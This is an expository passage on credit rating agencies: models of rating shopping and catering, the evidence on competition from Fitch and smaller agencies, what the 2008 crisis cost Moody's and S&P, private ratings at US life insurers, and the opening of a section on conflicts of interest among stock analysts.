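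The structure of the corporate bond market gives some reason to favour the learning explanation. Moody's and S&P both rated almost all large American corporate bonds, because many investors expected both ratings. A company could not easily punish S&P by leaving, so S&P had less to gain from a reputation for leniency than it did in structured finance. If companies had learned how to present themselves, their ratings could have become less accurate over time even if S&P was trying to be strict.

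## How issuers chose among ratings, and what competition did

A company that sold ordinary bonds in the United States could not easily avoid a strict rating, because Moody's and S&P would rate the bonds whether or not it paid them. An issuer of structured securities, however, could shop for the most generous rating and keep the others private. This rating shopping can make published ratings too high even if every agency reports exactly what it believes, so the fear of losing a reputation for honesty does not prevent the inflation.

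### The better of two honest ratings

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, built a model in which each agency's rating is an unbiased estimate of what a security will pay. Any one rating may be too high or too low, but the errors average zero. The issuer sees the ratings before deciding which to publish.

Suppose two agencies produce independent ratings, X and Y, which are normally distributed around the security's true quality with standard deviation σ. The higher of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them:

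max(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2

The higher of two ratings overstates quality by 0.56σ on average, and the highest of three by 0.85σ. The figure for two ratings is half the expected gap between them, because their average is unbiased. The difference X − Y has a standard deviation of √2 · σ, and the expected absolute value of a normal variable centred on zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the expected gap is 2σ/√π, or 1.13σ.

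Skreta and Veldkamp measure complexity by σ, because honest analysts disagree more about a security that is harder to assess. The table shows the average bias, in notches, for a simple bond and a complex security, using illustrative values of σ.

| Agencies the issuer consults | Simple bond (σ = 0.25 notches) | Complex security (σ = 2 notches) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.69 |
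| 5 | 0.29 | 2.33 |

Shopping for ratings hardly matters for a simple bond, however many agencies there are, but for a complex security, each additional agency the issuer consults makes the published rating less accurate on average.

These figures hold only if the agencies' errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the better of two ratings is too high by only 0.28σ. When agencies share a mistaken view of house prices, their ratings differ little and an issuer gains little by choosing among them, so shopping is a poor explanation for errors that all of them made together.

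An issuer does not always gain by hiding the lower of two ratings. Investors pay less for a security when they are unsure of its value, and a second rating makes them surer. Suppose investors initially expect a security to pay 100, with a variance of 4, and each rating has an error variance of 4. If they set their price by subtracting the remaining variance from the expected payoff, they would pay 96 for the security unrated.

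If the ratings are 101 and 99, publishing both raises the price to 98.67, while publishing only the higher one raises it to 98.50, so the issuer publishes both, leaving fees aside. If the ratings are 103 and 97, publishing both still raises the price to 98.67, but publishing only the higher one raises it to 99.50. The issuer hides the lower rating when the agencies disagree widely, which happens more often with complex securities.

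Skreta and Veldkamp show that an issuer who can choose which ratings to publish may prefer a more complex security because it offers a wider range of ratings, whereas one who must publish every rating prefers a simpler security. But if a security is so complex that its ratings are mostly noise, investors largely ignore them, issuers stop paying for them, and the bias disappears.

Skreta and Veldkamp use their model to answer the common objection that issuers had paid for ratings since the early 1970s without obvious trouble. They argue that issuers had always been able to shop for ratings but gained little from it until complex securities became common. Sales of CDOs backed by structured securities grew from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006.

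### What investors have to overlook

Shopping raises prices only if investors fail to allow for it. Skreta and Veldkamp assume that investors treat every published rating as unbiased and infer nothing from the absence of others. An investor who knew that σ was 2 notches, and that the issuer had published the better of two ratings, could subtract 1.13 notches and be right on average. If investors treated every missing rating as bad news, Skreta and Veldkamp expect issuers would end up publishing all their ratings.

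They defend the assumption by arguing that investors had learned from simple securities, whose published ratings were close to unbiased. Even a rational investor would need to see many complex securities succeed or fail before noticing that something had changed. This makes the assumption more plausible for a fast-growing new market than for an established one. In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, Skreta and Veldkamp acknowledged that after the crash the major buyers must have been somewhat aware of the danger. If those buyers now discounted ratings that issuers had selected, the problem had corrected itself, though another wave of financial innovation could bring it back.

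Discounting a rating correctly is hard because investors don't know how many agencies the issuer has consulted. In the example, the right discount on a single published rating is zero if the issuer asked one agency and 1.69 notches if it asked three. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's Investors Service, admitted in 2008 that there was a lot of rating shopping. In remarks that Bolton and colleagues quote, he said the market did not know "who's seen certain transactions but wasn't hired to rate those deals".

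### Why a second agency can make investors worse off

In Bolton and colleagues' model, agencies can lie and issuers can shop for ratings. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability p. An agency posts its fee and then receives a private signal of the investment's type, which is correct with probability e, the signal's precision. It proposes a rating to the issuer, who decides whether to buy it. No issuer would pay for a bad rating, which would lower the price of its security, so the agency earns its fee only if it proposes a good one.

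An agency that has seen a bad signal can still propose a good rating. The investment is then bad with probability e, the precision of the signal, and a bad investment defaults with probability p. Investors therefore catch the agency with probability e · p and ignore it from then on. If the agency would lose future business worth R, it inflates the rating when the fee is larger than e · p · R. With e = 0.9, p = 0.5 and R = 8, that threshold is 3.6.

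The agency's fee depends on how many investors are trusting. In a simplified example with a fixed price of 5 per unit, every investor buys one unit if there is no rating, and a trusting investor buys two after seeing a good rating. If the agency rates everything good, sophisticated investors learn nothing from the rating and still buy one.

When 40 per cent of investors are trusting, the inflated rating raises the issuer's average income per investor from 5 to 7, so the issuer will pay at most 2 for it. The agency would take an expected loss of 3.6 to earn 2, so it does better to tell the truth. If 80 per cent are trusting and the agency and the investment are unchanged, the average rises from 5 to 9. The issuer will then pay up to 4, which is more than the expected loss, so the agency inflates the rating.

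The threshold of 3.6 is probably too high, because Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can tell a lie from an honest mistake once an investment defaults, an assumption they call somewhat extreme. If investors could recognise only half of the lies, the threshold would fall to 1.8 and the agency would inflate its ratings in both cases.

In this model, competition has mixed effects on lying. A second good rating is worth less to an issuer than the first, so each of two agencies must charge less than a single agency could, and the smaller fee gives it less reason to lie. But each agency also has less future business to protect. Competition does clearer harm by letting issuers shop for ratings, even when both agencies are honest.

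Suppose half of all investments are good and each agency's signal is right 80 per cent of the time. With a single honest agency, an investment with a good rating has an 80 per cent chance of being good, and trusting investors are right to believe this. With two honest agencies whose errors are independent, 34 per cent of investments get a good rating from both. Those investments have a 94 per cent chance of being good, so investors can learn more from two ratings than from one.

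Issuers can mislead investors when the agencies disagree, which happens for 32 per cent of investments. One good rating and one bad rating cancel out, so the investment has an even chance of being good. If the issuer publishes only the good rating, trusting investors think the chance is 80 per cent. A bad investment has a 20 per cent chance of getting a good rating from one agency, but a 36 per cent chance of getting at least one good rating from two agencies.

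Bolton and colleagues found that, under a wide range of assumptions, this harm outweighs the value of the extra information, so investors, issuers and agencies as a group are better off with one agency than with two. In a two-period version, which derives the value of a reputation instead of assuming it, the group is always better off with one. They nonetheless recommend upfront fees, compulsory disclosure of every rating and oversight of the agencies' methods, rather than a monopoly.

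The result depends heavily on trusting investors, who lose from a second agency because they ignore what a missing rating implies. If everyone understood what a missing rating implies, a second agency would look much more useful.

### Fitch's growth in corporate bonds

Many policymakers expected more competition to improve ratings. Paul Schott Stevens, who led the trade association for American investment funds, told senators that "robust competition" was the best way to promote the integrity and reliability of ratings. The rise of Fitch let economists test this. Fitch had long been much smaller than Moody's and S&P. New managers recapitalised it in 1989, and it then grew, partly through a merger in 1997 and two acquisitions in 2000. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

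Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, examined how ratings from Moody's and S&P changed as Fitch's share increased, using the fact that Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, Fitch's average share rose from 17 to 42 per cent in real estate but only from 12 to 15 per cent in air, water and road transport and pipelines. They controlled for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected every industry in the same year.

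Ratings from the two older agencies became more favourable as Fitch's share grew. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, the average company's rating was 0.19 notches higher, equivalent to a one-notch upgrade for about one company in five. When Becker and Milbourn followed the same companies over time and controlled for their finances, the estimate fell to one in nine and became less statistically certain. The effect was larger for companies with more debt, which have more to gain from a good rating.

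Ratings also became less informative. The link between ratings and bond yields was about a third weaker in industries where Fitch had a large share (the 75th percentile) than in those where it had a small share (the 25th). The change in default prediction was bigger. In one estimate, where competition was low, companies that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies, but only 2.2 times as likely where competition was high.

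Becker and Milbourn thought the most likely reason was that competition had reduced the value of a good reputation. In the earlier example of the honesty condition, an adviser with future business worth 100 refused gains of up to 9. If a new rival cuts the value of that business to 70, the adviser refuses gains only up to 6.3. But the rating business was growing quickly. Moody's revenue rose about fivefold between 1997 and 2007, which should have given it more to lose. Becker and Milbourn answered that the growth was concentrated in structured finance, and that a larger market can raise the rewards for lax ratings as well as strict ones.

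Becker and Milbourn found that ratings were higher where Fitch was more active. Ratings shopping can't easily explain this, because companies could not drop Moody's or S&P, which both rated over 99.95 per cent of the corporate bonds that Fitch rated. Bonds with a Fitch rating also tended to have slightly lower ratings from the other two agencies, which suggests that disappointed companies went to Fitch for another opinion. That would instead make ratings look lower where Fitch was more active.

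Companies did have one good reason to want a third rating. Until July 2005, an influential Lehman Brothers bond index classified each bond by the lower of its Moody's and S&P ratings. The index then switched to the middle of the Moody's, S&P and Fitch ratings. Under the old rule, a bond that Moody's rated investment grade and S&P rated junk was classified as junk. Under the new rule, the company still could not hide S&P's rating, but an investment-grade rating from Fitch could make the bond investment grade. A study by Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann found that Fitch's ratings did serve as a tiebreaker between investment grade and junk.

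Fitch did not enter industries at random, which is a harder problem for Becker and Milbourn. If Fitch had grown fastest where borrowing was booming, the boom itself might have raised ratings. They found no reliable link between Fitch's share and an industry's debt, profits or number of new ratings. Fitch also does not seem to have grown faster where companies were harder to assess, since accounting figures predicted defaults as well in industries where its share was high as in those where it was low.

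The main challenge came from Bae, Kang and Wang (2015). In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, they controlled for unobserved industry characteristics and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. They attributed both the higher ratings and Fitch's growth to something else about these industries. Becker and Milbourn had controlled for differences that stay the same over time, but an industry can also change in ways that company accounts do not capture.

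Because of this criticism, the rise in ratings is doubtful evidence that competition inflates them. The criticism doesn't settle whether ratings became less informative, because an agency can get worse at distinguishing safe companies from risky ones without changing its average grade. In a later literature review, *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?*, Bae, Driss and Roberts (2017) treat the effect of competition on corporate ratings as an open question, but find a much stronger link between competition and inflated ratings in structured finance.

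### AAA from both agencies

Shopping for structured ratings is hard to study because the ratings that issuers reject stay private, so researchers have to look for indirect signs. If honest agencies disagree and issuers publish only favourable ratings, a security with a single AAA rating should be riskier than one with two independent AAA ratings, because its issuer may have rejected a lower rating from a second agency.

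Benmelech and Dlugosz found this pattern in asset-backed securities, where tranches with only one rating had more downgrades. But they were cautious about blaming the collapse on ratings shopping, because most tranches in their sample had ratings from two or three agencies. The data for this comparison ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found the reverse in CDOs. They compared shopping with rating catering, in which an agency loosens its standards to match a more lenient competitor. Under catering, a second AAA rating adds little reassurance, because the second agency may have given it only to avoid losing the business.

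Their broadest sample covered 2,790 CDOs from 1997 to 2007. By value, 84.7 per cent of the AAA tranches rated by Moody's or S&P were rated by both. When both agencies rated a tranche and at least one gave it AAA, the other agreed 96.3 per cent of the time. Issuers evidently did not usually publish one good rating and suppress the other.

Investors paid more for AAA tranches rated by both agencies, accepting lower yields, but those tranches defaulted more often than tranches rated by only one. The comparison can't establish the cause, because bankers may have sought two ratings for the deals that were hardest to sell. Still, it contradicts the simple theory of ratings shopping, in which a second honest AAA rating is a sign of lower risk.

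Griffin and colleagues compared the assumptions that two rating agencies had put into their models for 716 CDOs. The agencies usually approved identical AAA tranches, even though they disagreed widely about risk. Their estimates of default probability differed by an average of 30.3 per cent, and their estimates of how closely defaults were linked differed by 57.2 per cent. When Griffin and colleagues put both sets of assumptions into the same model, the resulting AAA tranches differed in size by 10.5 per cent.

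Discretionary adjustments closed much of the gap between the agencies' models. When Moody's model supported a AAA tranche 10 per cent larger than S&P's model did, S&P typically approved one about 7 per cent larger than its own model supported. When S&P's assumptions about the collateral were more favourable by the same amount, Moody's adjusted upwards by about 3.5 per cent. Griffin and Tang had earlier shown that such adjustments were common and hard to justify from the features of the deals. A rival's more lenient assessment partly explains them.

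This could happen without the agencies talking to each other, because the investment banker arranging a deal dealt with both and could tell one what the other would approve. Eric Kolchinsky, who had run Moody's ratings of CDOs backed by asset-backed securities, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had managed to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

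Larger upward adjustments to ratings predicted more downgrades later, which suggests that the agencies were not learning from each other, since learning should have improved the ratings. Some of Griffin and colleagues' results for S&P do fit the learning explanation. S&P's adjustments followed Moody's view of the collateral in both directions, as they might if careful analysts revised their estimates after finding that other specialists disagreed. But S&P later downgraded a CDO further where it had originally considered the collateral riskier than Moody's did, and Moody's did the same where it had been the more pessimistic. Each agency seems to have returned to the opinion it had set aside when the banker was choosing whom to hire.

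Bond yields at issue reflected neither the adjustments nor the disagreements behind them. Investors saw two AAA ratings and had no reason to suspect that one agency's model had supported a lower rating.

Shopping and catering are closely connected, because an agency relaxes its standards only if the issuer can go elsewhere. If every agency relaxes them, no issuer has to leave, and researchers will find few rejected ratings however strong the pressure was. This may help to reconcile the evidence from CDOs with Benmelech and Dlugosz's. If an agency refused to relax its standards, the security was left with a single rating, which was a warning to investors, but if the agency did relax them, investors saw two ratings that were no more useful than one.

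### Newcomers with different customers

Competition has had different effects in different rating markets. Becker and Milbourn cite a study by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, which found that S&P made insurance company ratings more informative when it began competing with A.M. Best. Going from one agency to two may help more than going from two to three, although the insurance result depends on a particular model of what each rating should have been.

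The Canadian agency Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS) is a later example. Griffin and colleagues report Kisgen and Strahan's finding that its ratings were more optimistic before American regulators recognised it, which would be a sensible way for a newcomer to attract issuers. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of governments' ratings from 2000 to 2016, also describes DBRS as relatively lenient. It reports that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, as they would if they were catering to issuers, but lower ratings after DBRS did, so established agencies evidently do not always copy a lenient rival. It also finds that stricter regulation weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

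Egan-Jones, which earns its fees from investors, had a different effect from Fitch. According to Griffin and colleagues, Xia found in 2012 that competition from Egan-Jones had improved S&P's corporate ratings, especially for companies that outsiders found hard to assess. An issuer cannot use Egan-Jones as a threat in the same way, because Egan-Jones does not need to win the issuer's business. Investors can also compare its ratings with S&P's, which makes an inflated rating easier to spot. Hong and Kacperczyk likewise found that competition improved the work of stock analysts, whose research investors pay for indirectly.

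## What exposure cost the rating agencies

If reputation disciplines rating agencies, exposure should have cost them business. By the end of 2008, many mortgage ratings had clearly been wrong, and over the next few years investigators and economists published much of the evidence about why. Moody's and S&P lost a lot of income in the crash, but it recovered within a few years.

### Revenue, share prices and settlements

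Moody's reported ratings revenue of $1.78 billion in 2007 and about $1.2 billion in 2008. From 2008 to 2011, it earned about $1.7 billion less from ratings than it would have at the 2007 rate, a shortfall a little under its 2007 ratings revenue. Annual ratings revenue passed its 2007 level in 2012 and reached about $3.8 billion in 2024, roughly 40 per cent more than in 2007 after inflation. S&P's ratings business also recovered, and brought in about $4.4 billion in 2024.

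Even the $1.7 billion overstates what distrust cost Moody's, because there was much less to rate. *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market* (Baghai and Becker, 2016) counts around 200 American commercial mortgage securities deals a year between 2005 and 2007, and fewer than 50 at the low point in 2008. An agency with a perfect record would have lost most of that income too. Issuers also did not move to other agencies in large numbers. Swedroe's *Private Ratings, Hidden Risks* reports that S&P, Moody's and Fitch still account for roughly 95 per cent of outstanding ratings from agencies registered with US regulators.

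Moody's shares fell by about 80 per cent between early 2007 and March 2009, while the American stock market fell by more than half. Moody's shares were back above their old peak by the end of 2013 and worth about six times that peak by the end of 2024. One of the sharpest later falls came in February 2013, when shares in McGraw-Hill, S&P's parent company, lost nearly 14 per cent in a day after news broke that the Justice Department was about to sue S&P over its mortgage ratings.

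S&P settled that case and related state lawsuits in February 2015 for $1.375 billion. Moody's settled similar claims in January 2017 for $864 million. As part of its settlement, S&P agreed to a statement of facts. *Are CLO Collateral and Tranche Ratings Disconnected?* (Griffin and Nickerson, 2020) quotes a passage in which S&P executives complained that the company would not downgrade weak assets because it feared losing business.

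Moody's paid about as much as it had earned from structured finance in 2007 alone, and it paid ten years later. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, $864 million due in ten years is worth about $530 million today, so even a manager who had foreseen the payment in 2007 would have had only a modest reason to turn business away. The settlements were also legal penalties, which in theory reputational discipline should have made unnecessary.

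### Customers who need a rating, accurate or not

The law professor Frank Partnoy had offered an explanation for this resilience before the mortgage boom began, in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999). He described rating agencies as prospering even though their ratings gave investors less and less information. He argued that the agencies often downgraded borrowers only after the bad news was public, so ratings could match defaults fairly well without having predicted them.

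His answer was that agencies had moved from selling information to selling "regulatory licences", his term for the benefits a good rating brings under rules that refer to ratings. *Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2014) traces such rules back to 1931, when a US bank regulator let banks carry bonds rated BBB or better at book value but made them mark lower-rated bonds to market prices. From 1936 banks could hold only bonds that at least two agencies rated investment grade. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tied brokers' capital to ratings from a short list of approved agencies, which also protected those agencies from new competitors.

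Partnoy wanted regulators to remove ratings from their rules and use credit spreads instead. Spreads are also flawed, since they shrink in booms and rise when a bond is merely hard to sell.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules, which gives a rough test of Partnoy's theory. If the rating agencies had mainly been selling regulatory licences, their revenue should have fallen, but it grew. This counts against the strongest version of the theory, but only weakly, because state insurance regulators, private contracts and many funds' own investment policies continued to rely on ratings.

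*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) showed how such rules can make informative ratings unprofitable even when investors are fully rational. Suppose, for illustration, that an agency rates 100 bonds, half good and half bad. A good bond is worth $10 more to investors than it costs to finance, and a bad bond $10 less. The agency can tell them apart by spending $2 on each bond, and it can charge issuers for all the value its ratings create. Now suppose that a rule lets buyers hold less capital against any AAA bond, which makes the bond worth more to them.

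| Regulatory benefit of a AAA rating, per bond | Profit from examining every bond and rating only the good ones AAA | Profit from rating all 100 bonds AAA unexamined |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $300 | $0 |
| $4 | $500 | $400 |
| $8 | $700 | $800 |

The agency earns more by examining nothing once the regulatory benefit exceeds $6. If the bonds are more complex and each examination costs $4, that threshold falls to $2, so in the model complex securities lose informative ratings first. Reputation can't prevent this, because exposure would tell investors nothing new. They already know the ratings are uninformative and buy the bonds anyway for the regulatory benefit.

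### The case that issuer-pays was not to blame

Cole and Cooley use a similar argument to defend the issuer-pays model. They argue that reputation keeps ratings honest whoever pays for them, and that regulators' reliance on ratings probably did more damage than the agencies' conflict of interest. They call much of the concern about that conflict a distraction. The paper discloses that Cooley had sat on the board of managers of S&P's ratings company and was still a consultant to it. A 2023 revision, *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, keeps the argument about regulation.

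In their model an agency charges a fee c for each rating and can either spend e on producing an informed one or issue a random grade for nothing. Investors learn the truth at the end of the period, and an agency that has issued random grades never sells another. With a discount factor β, an honest agency earns (c − e)/(1 − β) per rating over its lifetime, and a dishonest one earns c once. Honesty therefore pays if

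(c − e)/(1 − β) > c, which simplifies to c > e/β

If an informed rating costs $9 and β is 0.9, the fee must be more than $10 to give an agency a profit margin worth protecting by staying honest. A price war that pushed the fee below $10 would remove the agency's reason to be careful.

The result depends heavily on investors catching a dishonest agency quickly, and mortgage ratings took years to fail. If investors took five periods to catch the agency, the condition would become c > e/β⁵, and the fee would have to exceed $15.24. The required margin over cost would rise from 11 per cent to 69 per cent.

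Cole and Cooley also consider regulation. If a rule restricts investors who like risk to bonds with the safest grade, those investors will prefer an agency that gives that grade to riskier bonds, and the agency sells more ratings by doing so. It can still rate everything else honestly. Cole and Cooley think something like this happened before 2008, and that the agencies seem to have lost their reputation only for the mortgage securities they got wrong, in a market that was shrinking anyway.

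Regulation alone does not explain why large issuers received more favourable ratings than small ones, because a AAA bond gives buyers the same capital relief whoever issued it. The studies of large issuers suggest that commercial pressure from clients also mattered. The two explanations are compatible, because issuers press harder for a rating that is worth more to them.

### S&P's exclusion from one market

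S&P lost its place in part of the commercial mortgage market because of a procedural mistake that began in December 2010, when it changed a calculation it used for "fusion" securities, which combine large and small property loans. The new method tended to require smaller cushions against losses, but S&P's reports to investors still showed figures from the old one. In July 2011, after investors asked questions, S&P withdrew its preliminary ratings from a $1.5 billion Goldman Sachs deal that was about to close, which delayed the deal for weeks.

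Issuers then stopped hiring S&P for fusion deals, and it rated none for more than a year. But they continued to hire it for other commercial mortgage securities, where Baghai and Becker found no comparable loss of market share. The damage to S&P's reputation didn't spread even to a closely related product, which is evidence against the theory that an agency risks its whole business whenever it rates a single product.

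In September 2012, S&P published new criteria that some investors called lenient, and within weeks JP Morgan hired it to rate a deal. JP Morgan also hired three other agencies to rate the deal, which some investors took as a sign that the bank expected doubts about S&P.

In Baghai and Becker's sample, which starts in 2008, S&P never disagreed with Moody's or Fitch about a fusion tranche before the mishap. Afterwards its ratings were on average about a tenth of a notch higher than theirs, or about a fifth to a quarter of a notch higher excluding tranches that every agency rated AAA. The gap appeared only in large deals and deals from important issuers.

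The differences are small, and S&P rated only 32 fusion deals in the sample. Baghai and Becker acknowledge that S&P may have regained some market share by cutting its fees. Still, losing business evidently did not make S&P stricter than its rivals. In January 2015 the SEC also penalized S&P, which agreed to pay it about $58 million, pay two states another $19 million, and stay out of the fusion market for a year.

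### Corporate loans in the pandemic

The pandemic tested whether agencies had become quicker to downgrade structured products. Collateralized loan obligations (CLOs) are CDOs backed by loans to companies, most of them rated speculative-grade. Moody's and S&P rate both the loans and the CLO tranches, so a researcher can compare how the same agency treats the same risk in each.

Griffin and Nickerson studied 1,185 collateralized loan obligations (CLOs) with $591 billion of debt. By the end of August 2020, S&P had downgraded 30 per cent of the loans in them and Moody's 26 per cent of those it rated, but the agencies had downgraded only about 2 per cent of the CLO tranches. The tranches' cushions against losses should absorb some of the damage, but issuers usually make the top tranches as large as the agency's rules allow, so the cushions are usually little bigger than those rules require.

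The agencies' own standards implied more downgrades than they made. Moody's had indicated that if the risk of a CLO's loans rose by 15 per cent, about 29 per cent of top-rated tranches would fall by a notch. None of the top-rated tranches in CLOs whose loan risk had risen that much had been downgraded. At S&P, 8 per cent of AAA tranches no longer met the main test in its model, but it had not downgraded any of them or put any on watch. The share would have been 13.4 per cent under the criteria S&P used before it changed them in 2019.

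CLO managers also traded to satisfy the models, selling lower-rated loans and buying loans that matured sooner, which the models score as safer. Griffin and Nickerson estimate that 17.25 per cent of CLOs would have failed S&P's test if managers had not sold the riskier loans.

The agencies may have been right to wait. Government support helped many borrowers survive, and AAA CLO tranches came through the pandemic without defaults. But a good outcome after a rescue does not show that the original judgement was sound, and the study does not establish whether the agencies were being patient or protecting clients. Griffin's interests are the opposite of Cooley's, since he owns consulting firms that investigate fraud, including in bonds. His study does show that the agencies acted quickly on companies, whose troubles everyone could see, and much more slowly on tranches that outsiders find hard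 to assess.

### Private ratings at life insurers

American life insurers now provide a large-scale test of the regulatory licence. State regulators use a bond's rating to set how much capital an insurer must hold against it. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the states' rules, usually converts an approved agency's rating into its own grade automatically. According to Mayer Brown's *NAIC Credit Rating Provider (E) Working Group Moves Toward Adoption* (2026), the NAIC graded more than 152,000 securities this way in 2024.

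Many ratings are now private letter ratings, which go only to the issuer and selected investors, so the public cannot compare them with what happens to the bonds. According to Swedroe, American life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5 to 12.2 per cent of their bonds. Three smaller agencies, KBRA, DBRS and Egan-Jones, supply about 86 per cent of these ratings. Researchers had used Egan-Jones's investor-paid ratings as a conflict-free standard for corporate bonds.

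*Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found that insurers facing much larger increases in required capital under a rule change bought more privately rated debt than other insurers did. The old rules required the same capital for every bond from AAA to A−. In 2017 the NAIC proposed a finer scale, which took effect in 2021 and gave each notch its own capital charge. Insurers say they use private ratings to keep sensitive information confidential, but if that were the reason, both groups should have bought similar amounts of privately rated debt.

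Drexler and Polacek then compared bonds with the same grade and found that insurers earned a spread 1.26 percentage points higher on new privately rated bonds than on publicly rated ones. Part of that difference compensated insurers for holding bonds that are hard to sell, and doesn't indicate a fault in the rating. But the privately rated bonds also had a higher default rate between 2020 and 2025, by 0.5 percentage points overall and 1.3 points among investment-grade bonds. Drexler and Polacek equate the first gap to one notch of rating inflation and the second to three.

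The higher yields suggest that buyers were not fooled. An insurer could gain from the lower capital requirement, just as a bank could with an overrated AAA bond. According to Drexler and Polacek, the investor also pays for a private rating. Having investors pay is a safeguard only if they want accuracy, and an insurer short of capital has reason to want a high grade. This is good evidence for Cole and Cooley's view that regulation can do more harm than the choice of who pays. Policyholders bear part of the risk but neither choose the agency nor see the rating.

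### The dispute over how large the gap is

In October 2025, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, said smaller agencies might face commercial pressure to give favourable grades (*BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings*, Financial Times, 2025). The number of insurers' securities rated by the big three had barely changed in recent years, while the number rated by smaller agencies had grown rapidly.

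An earlier NAIC study measured the gap using 109 securities that NAIC staff had graded and that later received private ratings. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* reports that the private ratings averaged 3.01 notches higher at small agencies and 1.9 notches higher at large ones, and that the difference moved 17 securities from junk to investment grade. The sample probably exaggerates the usual gap, because an insurer has most reason to seek a private rating when it dislikes the grade it already has. The NAIC withdrew the study after the industry objected, according to The Royal Gazette.

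Fitch used the NAIC's figures in a December 2024 report that criticised smaller agencies. KBRA replied that the data had already been retracted and that Fitch was trying to break into the private-credit market. Both points are fair, but Fitch's commercial motive doesn't disprove the gap. Competition of this kind could help, because an agency that hopes to take business from lenient rivals has a reason to expose them.

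The largest study so far is *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026), by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School. It uses filings by 650 life insurers and had not been peer-reviewed when Bloomberg reported on it in June in *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026). According to Swedroe, the researchers found that privately rated bonds were about twice as likely as publicly rated bonds of the same grade to be written down for credit losses within a year. The gap was even larger between bonds from the same issuer, so it is hard to explain by differences between borrowers. The researchers estimated that private ratings understated risk by 2.5 to 3.3 notches.

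The Columbia and Chicago studies reached different conclusions about which bonds have less reliable private ratings. Li and colleagues found that the gap within issuers was concentrated in junk bonds, whereas Drexler and Polacek found more inflation among investment-grade bonds. One study measured failure by write-downs and the other by defaults, so it is too early to settle the question.

KBRA disputed the Columbia study in *Private Credit*, a reply subtitled "Much Ado About Nothing". KBRA accepts that private ratings deserve scrutiny but argues that the evidence is too narrow to support claims of widespread inflation and systemic risk. Its best argument is that the effect is small relative to the industry's capital. Li and colleagues calculated that lowering private ratings by two notches would have raised insurers' required capital by an average of $4.5 billion a year, about 0.6 per cent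 of the $753 billion in capital that KBRA cites for the industry. However, the industry average can hide weak companies, and insurers owned by private equity firms hold a share of privately rated bonds about 10 percentage points above the average.

The collapses of the car-parts maker First Brands and the car lender Tricolor in September 2025, amid allegations of fraud, add little to this evidence. The Financial Times mentioned both in its report on the BIS warning, but First Brands' loans had public ratings from large agencies, so its collapse can't show whether private ratings are worse. The write-downs and defaults in insurers' own portfolios are better evidence, though they don't yet cover a deep recession.

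Criticism has not visibly reduced demand. Moody's estimates that insurers' holdings of private and illiquid bonds grew by $122 billion in 2025, to $807 billion (Recamara, 2026, *US life insurers' private credit push is creating liquidity and concentration risks*). This category is broader than privately rated bonds, and Moody's competes with the agencies that rate many of those bonds.

Regulators have begun to check ratings, which customers have little reason to do. Insurers must now give the NAIC a report explaining each private rating. If they can't, the NAIC treats the bond as roughly CCC and requires capital equal to 23.8 per cent of its value. Since January 2026 regulators have also been able to challenge individual ratings, partly by comparing a bond's yield with the yields on other bonds of the same grade. The rules thus use Partnoy's credit spreads to check ratings, though not to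 replace them.

The NAIC is also preparing a framework for assessing the agencies themselves. It published a revised draft in October 2026, with comments due by the 26th, and hopes to adopt the framework by year-end. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, warns that overly conservative rules could restrict useful investments and raise costs without making insurers safer.

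## How investment-banking business biased analysts' reports

Stock analysts who helped their employers win banking business from the companies they covered earned more, although those companies did not pay them for buy recommendations. This conflict of interest was less open than the one at the rating agencies, but it is easier to study because several analysts usually covered the same share, and only some of them worked for a bank that did business with the company.

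### How the money reached the report

Underwriting, the business of selling a company's new shares or bonds, gave banks the most obvious reason to want favourable research. A company going public wants analysts to follow its shares afterwards, because few investors have heard of it. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, cite surveys of executives who took companies public in the 1990s. About 75 per cent said that a bank's research department and the reputation of its analyst were key factors in choosing a lead underwriter. Even a junior role in a share sale gave a bank a relationship with the company, which improved its chances of leading the next sale. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, point out that analysts also faced pressure over companies their bank hoped to win as clients.

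Trading commissions also encouraged optimism, since buy recommendations could bring in orders from more clients. But a report did not reliably earn commissions for the broker that published it, because fund managers often took an idea from one broker and traded through another. Over a quarter or a year, they directed more of their trading to brokers whose research had helped them, which gave analysts some reason to be accurate.

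Analysts also needed access to company managers. A company could stop returning the calls of an analyst who criticised it. That made it harder for the analyst to forecast earnings and to arrange the meetings with executives that fund managers valued. Analysts faced this pressure even at brokers with no banking business. In 2000 the SEC barred companies from giving important information to favoured analysts before releasing it to the public. This made access less valuable, but private meetings continued.

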